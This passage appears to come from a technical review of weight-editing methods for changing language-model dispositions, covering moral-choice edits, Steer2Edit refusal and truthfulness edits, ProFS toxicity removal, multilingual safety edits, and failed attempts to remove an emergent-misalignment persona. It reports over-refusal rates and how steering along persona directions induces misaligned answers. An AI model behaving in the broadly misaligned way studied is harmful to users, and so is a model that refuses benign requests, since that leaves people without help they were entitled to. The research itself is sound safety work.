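|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
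| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

This fits other findings that one edit rarely harms general ability, but two of the tests look too insensitive to detect such harm. A GSM8K score of 99.6% is implausibly high for this model, especially since the prompt told it to give only a number. Sun and colleagues measured 74.7%. The scoring may have checked little more than whether the answer was a number. The BoolQ score is about what a model would get by always answering "True", since roughly 62% of the dataset's answers are "yes". None of the four tests covers refusal or everyday advice, where a change in moral outlook would matter most.

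### Passing a choice test by substitution

An edited model may not be doing what the editor wanted, even if it makes the intended choice in every test case, still does so when the labels are swapped, and gives the same factual answers as before. Ji (2026) showed this in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, using small models built for the purpose. The models chose between two community workshops, such as one for two people that the organisers had promised to run and one for five people that they had not. Before editing, the models always chose the promised workshop.

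The first models were small classifiers that received the workshop descriptions and a flag for one of three questions: which workshop to choose, which one keeps a promise, or which one helps more people. The scores for the two options were

$$f(x,q) = V\tanh(W_x x + W_q e_q + a) + c,$$

where $x$ encodes the descriptions and the flag $e_q$ selects one column of $W_q$ for each question. The edit overwrote the "choose" column with a copy of the "helps more people" column. Asked what to choose, the edited model therefore computed which workshop was larger.

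The edit worked perfectly on the original test. Across 12 trained models, it raised the share of conflicts in which the model chose the larger group, whichever option came first, from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on the factual questions stayed at 100%. Random changes of the same size to the same column produced the intended choice in 0.28% of cases.

Ji then scored the same answers against a more demanding policy, under which the model should keep a promise if breaking it would help only one or two more people, but should help the larger group if the gap is three or more. The edited models chose the larger group every time, so they passed every case with a large gap and failed every case with a small one. Promises no longer affected their choices, and the original test could not detect this because the larger group was the correct answer in every conflict.

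In a second experiment, Ji tried to change how much a promise counts. A small Transformer read the descriptions, and a separate formula scored each workshop as $n + w_p$, where $n$ is the number of people it would help and $w_p$ is a weight for the type of commitment. Training had set the weight at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji reset these weights to 2.5 and 4.5, so that three extra people would outweigh a promise and five would outweigh a pledge. The table shows how often the models made the choice this policy required with the options in both orders.

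| Model | Promise, gap 1–2: keep | Promise, gap 3–6: switch | Pledge, gap 1–4: keep | Pledge, gap 5–6: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights reset | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Choice replaced by "helps more people" | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Random change of the same size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

The two deliberate edits score identically on large gaps and differ only on small ones. The failures at 83.3% occurred because some models mistook a room number for the number of people. Another problem was that the new weights differ by exactly two, so a pledge and a promise tied whenever the promised workshop helped two more people. The model then picked whichever option came first.

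These are toy models. For both edits, the editor set the new weights directly, knowing from the design what each one did, rather than calculating them with a least-squares formula. Ji also tried to train less structured models on complete written prompts, but none learned both the original policy and the conditional one well enough to use. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone could find such weights in a real language model.

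The testing method still applies, because ROME's target search can also find a shortcut. A test of the group-project edit should include cases where the shortcut and the intended behaviour lead to different responses. For example, a model edited to share credit should still name its own contribution when a teacher asks who wrote which part.

### Editing in an expert's judgment

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to try to make a model evaluate business ideas as a particular person would, a less defined target than the labelled answers to moral scenarios. Nine experts had scored proposals based on patents on six criteria, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited Llama 3.1 with a few examples from each expert and counted how often it then gave other proposals exactly the same score as the expert.

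The match averaged 16.1% across the nine experts before editing and 29.4% after it. Putting a few scored examples in the prompt gave 27.1%, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave 33.3%. AlphaEdit beat fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but by less than five points each time. For one of the others, fine-tuning reached 45.9% and AlphaEdit 20.3%. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works for small adjustments and that fine-tuning is better when the expert's scores are far from the model's usual ones.

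AlphaEdit's average of 29.4% may somewhat overstate its performance. In a separate analysis by number of edits, the first edit raised the average match to 21.7%, and the highest average was 25.4%, after six edits. Further edits brought no steady gain. The researchers could have reached 29.4% by picking the best number of edits separately for each expert, which would favour AlphaEdit if they used the test scores to choose.

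Including the expert's way of judging in the edit did not help. The 29.4% came from edits that included only the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points. With examples of their reasoning added as well, the match was still below the background-only result for seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores when they filled in the questionnaire later. But AlphaEdit was designed for short subjects and answers, so it may handle long descriptions badly. Giving the model the same descriptions in its prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

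The gains also varied by criterion, with the match rising from 18.2% to 44.5% for technical validity, but only from 1.2% to 6.6% for innovativeness and from 11.7% to 12.9% for competitive advantage. A match of 1.2% is far worse than guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so the unedited model must have given innovativeness scores that the experts rarely used. An edit can raise the match by shifting all the scores up or down, without learning what the expert considers innovative. The study reports no baseline that always gives the expert's most common score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects the content of the proposals.

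Perfect agreement was never possible, because the experts' own scores were inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and all the others had moved by one point. An exact match of 29.4% is therefore less poor than it looks. The inconsistency also means that inserting one set of scores into a model as if they were facts partly fixes in place what the expert happened to think that day.

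## Closed-form edits designed for behaviour

Most dispositions have no obvious key, so some researchers start instead from a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with a behaviour. They then change the weights to increase or decrease what the model's layers contribute along that direction. These edits have changed refusal and truthfulness far more than AlphaEdit did, though they have often weakened other abilities somewhat.

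### The case for editing along a direction

Suppose a behaviour becomes more likely as the residual stream moves along a direction $v$, and let $\hat v$ be that direction scaled to length one. Every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream through some matrix $W$. An editor can rescale the part of that output that lies along $\hat v$:

$$W' = (I + c\,\hat v\hat v^\top)\,W.$$

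A positive $c$ strengthens this part of the output, and $c = -1$ removes it, while the rest stays the same. The editor doesn't need a key or a search for a target value. The change is permanent, whereas steering has to alter the activations every time the model runs, which complicates the software that serves it.

This assumes that the behaviour tracks a direction. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides similar evidence for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

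Before any such training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. The main directions of this difference were similar across four unrelated domains. As Nadaf added larger amounts of these persona directions to the unmodified model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the responses stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

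### Steer2Edit step by step

Steer2Edit, the method Sun and colleagues compared with AlphaEdit, converts steering vectors into weight changes. It treats each attention head's output matrix and each feed-forward neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$ as a separate component of the model.

The steering vector for a block is the block's average output over responses that show the behaviour, minus its average over responses that don't. For refusal, the researchers compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones, so the vector may represent harmful subject matter as well as refusal.

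Each component $W_i$ then receives a rank-one change, $\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\hat k_i^\top$, which the method builds in three steps.

1. The output direction is the steering vector $\hat v_i$. Sun and colleagues require that the edit change nothing at right angles to this vector, and a rank-one change can meet that condition only by writing along it.
2. The input direction $\hat k_i$ is $W_i^\top v_i$, scaled to length one. For an input $q$, the component already contributes $v_i^\top W_i q$ along the steering vector, and this choice makes the added contribution exactly proportional to the existing one.
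3. The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on the component's alignment $g_i$, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input:

$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} (g_i - t)/s & \text{if } g_i > t,\\ (g_i + t)/s & \text{if } g_i < -t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad\text{with } t = \rho\alpha \text{ and } s = \rho - t.$$

The last formula is a soft threshold that maximises the sum of $g_i\lambda_i$ minus a penalty on the size of the edits. Here $\rho$ sets the penalty's weight, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty favours leaving components unchanged. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the threshold $t$ is 0.16. A head with an alignment of 0.15 stays unchanged, one with 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and one with −0.20 gets −1, which weakens its opposition to the behaviour.

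Steer2Edit is closed-form, but it drops the covariance-weighted solve that ROME and its successors use. The second step asks for the highest correlation between the added and existing contributions. Two proportional quantities correlate perfectly whatever the inputs are, so the covariance of the inputs has no effect on the answer. Substituting the three choices into the update gives

$$W_i' = (I + c_i\,\hat v_i\hat v_i^\top)\,W_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^\top\hat v_i\|}.$$

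Steer2Edit therefore amplifies or reduces what each component already contributes. It cannot make a component respond to a new kind of request, and it has no term that protects harmless inputs. A head that contributes to refusal on a harmless question will contribute more after the edit. The main protection is the threshold, which leaves most components unchanged.

Someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and separate values of $\rho$ for attention and feed-forward components. Sun and colleagues tried up to 125 combinations for each model and behaviour, then searched a finer grid around the promising ones. The search takes only minutes, but the method depends on a good validation set.

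### What Steer2Edit gains and costs

The Steer2Edit paper compares its method with three ways of steering activations. The tests measured refusal under jailbreak attacks in Llama 2 and Mistral, truthfulness in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and the length of reasoning in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron. At matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest of the three by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning.

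Matching performance in this way allows a fair comparison between methods, but it hides how much performance is lost relative to the unedited model. The table shows this loss. Its last two columns average the scores for maths, programming and commonsense questions.

| Model and behaviour | Behaviour, before | Behaviour, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), refusal | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
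| Llama 2 (70B), refusal | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), refusal | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B), truthfulness | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 lost almost a third of its average score on the other tasks, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Steering reached only 78.9% refusals in that model but kept its average score at 48.1%, a result some developers would prefer. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also handles images, barely fell. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the loss varies so much between models.

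Shortening the reasoning may also have reduced accuracy more than the summary suggests. The edited Qwen3 scored 44.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A variant that used a different input direction scored 67.5%, with much longer reasoning.

The safety edit did more than make the model refuse more requests in general. On about 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the smaller Llama 2 refused 60.1% before the edit and 66.4% after it. Steering led to a similar rate of mistaken refusals (65.8%) but raised refusals under attack to only 60.5%, compared with 88% for the edit.

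The truthfulness result depended somewhat on which model labelled the examples. Replacing the labelling model with Claude Opus 4.6 gave a smaller gain on TruthfulQA, to 50.6%, but raised the average on other tasks to 66.3%. The two labelling models agreed on 84% of the answers.

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning the models on responses that showed the desired behaviour, using either full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or rank-one LoRA. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often made the models refuse harmless requests, and performance on other tasks dropped sharply, especially in Mistral. Full fine-tuning also improved truthfulness modestly and shortened reasoning about as well as steering did. Rank-one LoRA had little effect on any of the three behaviours.

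This is a weak version of fine-tuning, however, because a model trained only on refusals has no examples of when it should help. Steer2Edit did use such examples, since helpful answers to harmless requests went into its steering vector. Fine-tuning on both refusals and helpful answers would be a fairer comparison.

### Removing toxicity with ProFS

ProFS removes the output along unwanted directions completely. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, designed it to make models less toxic. They used 500 pairs of texts, each with an ordinary version and a toxic one. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the ordinary text from those for the toxic text and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix $T$. They then removed the component of every row along $\mu$, the average activation for ordinary text, and computed the strongest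 directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in what remained with a singular value decomposition. The edit is

$$W_{\text{out}}' = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\right)W_{\text{out}},$$

which they applied to every layer from about the middle of the model upwards.

In GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to general topics such as nations and globalisation. The researchers therefore removed two directions from this model, though they removed ten from each of the larger models. They had to leave out $\mu$ because it carries common words and punctuation. When they didn't, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the text became nonsense.

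ProFS was compared with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO used 2,000 pairs, four times as many as ProFS.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
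| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, usually with a small loss of fluency. DPO hardly changed OPT or GPT-J, so those two runs are weak evidence of what well-tuned preference training can do. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity. The directions removed from GPT-2 Medium mainly represented swear words, so some of the improvement there may be a change in vocabulary more than a drop in hostility.

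Wrong labels hardly affect ProFS. Swapping the toxic and ordinary texts in a pair only changes the sign of one row of $T$, and the directions depend on $T^\top T$, where the sign cancels. The results barely changed even with half the labels wrong, when the labels carry no information about which texts are toxic. The limitation is that ProFS removes whatever distinguishes the two sets most strongly, and would remove the same directions if someone wanted a more toxic model. Removal works for toxicity because text without toxicity is ordinary text, but it is less suited to adding a behaviour.

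ProFS did pass one broader test, however. Uppaal and colleagues used it to edit Mistral with 500 examples of general preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A judging model preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

The ProFS paper interprets the method as a less noisy version of a single DPO step. Its measurements offer some support, since DPO's first gradients overlapped with the toxic directions more than random matrices did. The derivation is less convincing because its simplified model puts the toxic directions on the input side of the weight change, whereas ProFS removes them from the output side.

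### Carrying refusals from English to other languages

A chat model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Bengali. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to close this gap with a least-squares edit much closer to MEMIT than to Steer2Edit. They translated harmful requests into seven languages and used the model's activations on the English versions as targets for the translations. This avoids having to work out what the activations should be, which is one of the hardest parts of editing a disposition.

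They first identified "safety neurons", the feed-forward neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and changed only the weights leading into them. Let the columns of $K$ be the layer's inputs for harmful requests in other languages, and the columns of $R$ the gaps between the English targets and the current values. Let $K_0$ hold the inputs for harmless requests. In the notation used for MEMIT, the edit minimises

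$$\|\Delta W K - R\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\Delta W K_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) \le r.$$

The first two terms are MEMIT's objective, with harmless requests in place of Wikipedia. The second term penalises changes on harmless requests but does not forbid them, although Liang and colleagues call it a null-space constraint. The third term keeps the weight change small.

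Setting $Q = KK^\top + \gamma K_0K_0^\top + \lambda I$, the solution without the rank limit is $RK^\top Q^{-1}$. With the limit, it is

$$\Delta W = \left[RK^\top Q^{-1/2}\right]_r Q^{-1/2},$$

where $[\cdot]_r$ keeps only the $r$ largest singular values. Rescaling by $Q^{-1/2}$ before this step means that the calculation discards the parts that contribute least to the objective. The limit itself mattered little. In the smallest Llama 3.2, ranks from 4 to 512 all left between 14.9% and 17.5% of answers unsafe. The formula is exact for this objective, but it ignores the nonlinear function that follows the edited weights, so the activations need not reach their targets exactly.

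The test used 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages, including English. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. MPO, the comparison method, uses preference training to transfer safety between languages.

| Model | Unsafe, unedited | Unsafe, edit | Unsafe, MPO | Unsafe, MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 28.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
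| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 60.9% | 47.7% | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The edit reduced unsafe answers in all seven models tested. It worked better than MPO in both Llama models but worse in the Qwen models, and combining the two methods gave the fewest unsafe answers in total in every model. The effect varied by language. In the smaller Llama model, unsafe answers in Bengali fell only from 179 to 144. In Hebrew, they rose slightly in both Llama models, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46.

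Scores for multilingual maths and general knowledge fell by at most 2.5 points. These tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure whether the edited models refuse too often. In the smallest Llama, leaving out one of the two sets of protected reference texts lowered maths accuracy from 18.4% to 11.0% without making the model any safer.

The edit carries over a disposition the model already has in English, so its success doesn't show that the same formula could create a disposition the model doesn't have in any language.

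### Sparse and distributed behaviours

Steer2Edit's strengths $\lambda_i$ also show which components an effective edit changes. In Sun and colleagues' best edits, safety and truthfulness depended mainly on a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to many feed-forward neurons across the layers. Editing only one kind of component at a time gave the same pattern. Without the threshold, the dense refusal edit evidently broke Llama 2, which then refused almost no harmful requests under attack and scored only 6.3% on the other tasks.

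Liang and colleagues, by contrast, improved safety by editing only feed-forward neurons. Both results can be right if the model can produce refusals in several ways. Wang and Veitch's experiment with random heads showed that knowing where edits work is weak evidence about where the model stores a behaviour. That knowledge is still useful for planning the next edit.

Toxicity appears to be more distributed. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that the most clearly toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in four models. The rest came from shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. An edit along one direction could still work, since thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to that direction.

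A behaviour is harder to edit when it involves several directions. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* suggests that toxicity may be one such behaviour, with hate speech and abusive language, for example, lying along different directions. In a preliminary test on GPT-2 Medium, most neurons did not align consistently with any of the three directions examined. This favours removing a set of directions, as ProFS does, over using a single steering vector.

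### Three edits that left a bad persona in place

Nadaf had strong evidence that the persona directions influence behaviour, but could not remove emergent misalignment by editing the weights afterwards. Most of these tests measured the model's probability of giving a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one.

The first edit was meant to remove a general disposition to behave badly while keeping the ability to portray a bad character. It reduced the ability more than the disposition, although the difference was within the margin of error. The second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three models that narrow training had made misaligned. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment in any of them.

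In the third, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the outputs of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Adding the directions back to the activations then caused misalignment at the same dose as before the edit. This is a somewhat unfair test of the edit, because adding a vector directly to the activations bypasses the edited matrices. But Nadaf also extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, and about 97% of the result lay within the directions that the edit was meant to remove.

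Removing the persona directions from a misaligned model's activations as it ran worked better, but eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The directions therefore seem to account for only part of the behaviour, unless this method of removing them was too weak.

Intervening during training had larger effects. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout narrow training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also did not learn the narrow bad advice. Nadaf cautions that both results come from the same alignment ratings, so the second is not independent evidence of lost ability.

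Another method prevented training from changing the weights along a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls the write core, derived from the weight changes of the three misaligned models. This constraint lowered the preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as a random constraint did, though the statistical evidence was borderline. It also reduced a score for portraying a capable bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint caused no such loss.

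### Why the edits missed

The three edits relied on the simplifying assumption that the weights responsible for a persona direction write along that direction. But an earlier layer can write something quite different, which later layers turn into the persona direction.

Let $p$ be the persona direction at layer 24, and suppose a matrix at layer 10 adds a small vector $u$. To a first approximation, the layers in between multiply $u$ by some matrix $J$, so the change along $p$ at layer 24 is

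$$p^\top J u = (J^\top p)^\top u.$$

The direction to edit at layer 10 is therefore $J^\top p$, which may differ greatly from $p$. In two dimensions, take

$$p = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top p = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing $p$ from the layer 10 output stops the matrix from writing $(1,0)$, which would have moved the persona score by 1, but the matrix can still write $(0,1)$, which moves the score by 4.

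Nadaf did not take $J$ into account in any of the three edits. The edited directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as little as random directions would, while the narrow training had concentrated its changes in the write core roughly a hundred times more than expected by chance. A related experiment fits this explanation. When Nadaf prevented the training from updating the weights along the persona directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

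Steer2Edit and ProFS also ignore $J$, but they do change behaviour. Steer2Edit computes a separate vector for each block, edits components throughout the model and searches for the best strength. ProFS edits the upper half of the model, so fewer layers remain to transform whatever the edit doesn't remove. These differences may explain their success, but neither method has been tested on removing a disposition that narrow training had just installed.

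An edit in other directions could still succeed, because all three of Nadaf's attempts used essentially the same basis in one 14-billion-weight model. Nadaf did not edit the write core after training or calculate the directions $J^\top p$. At least one successful edit must exist, because the narrow training stored its changes in separate LoRA weights, and subtracting all of them restores the original model exactly. Finding a smaller edit that removes the disposition but keeps anything useful the same training taught is harder, especially when the original weights are no longer available.
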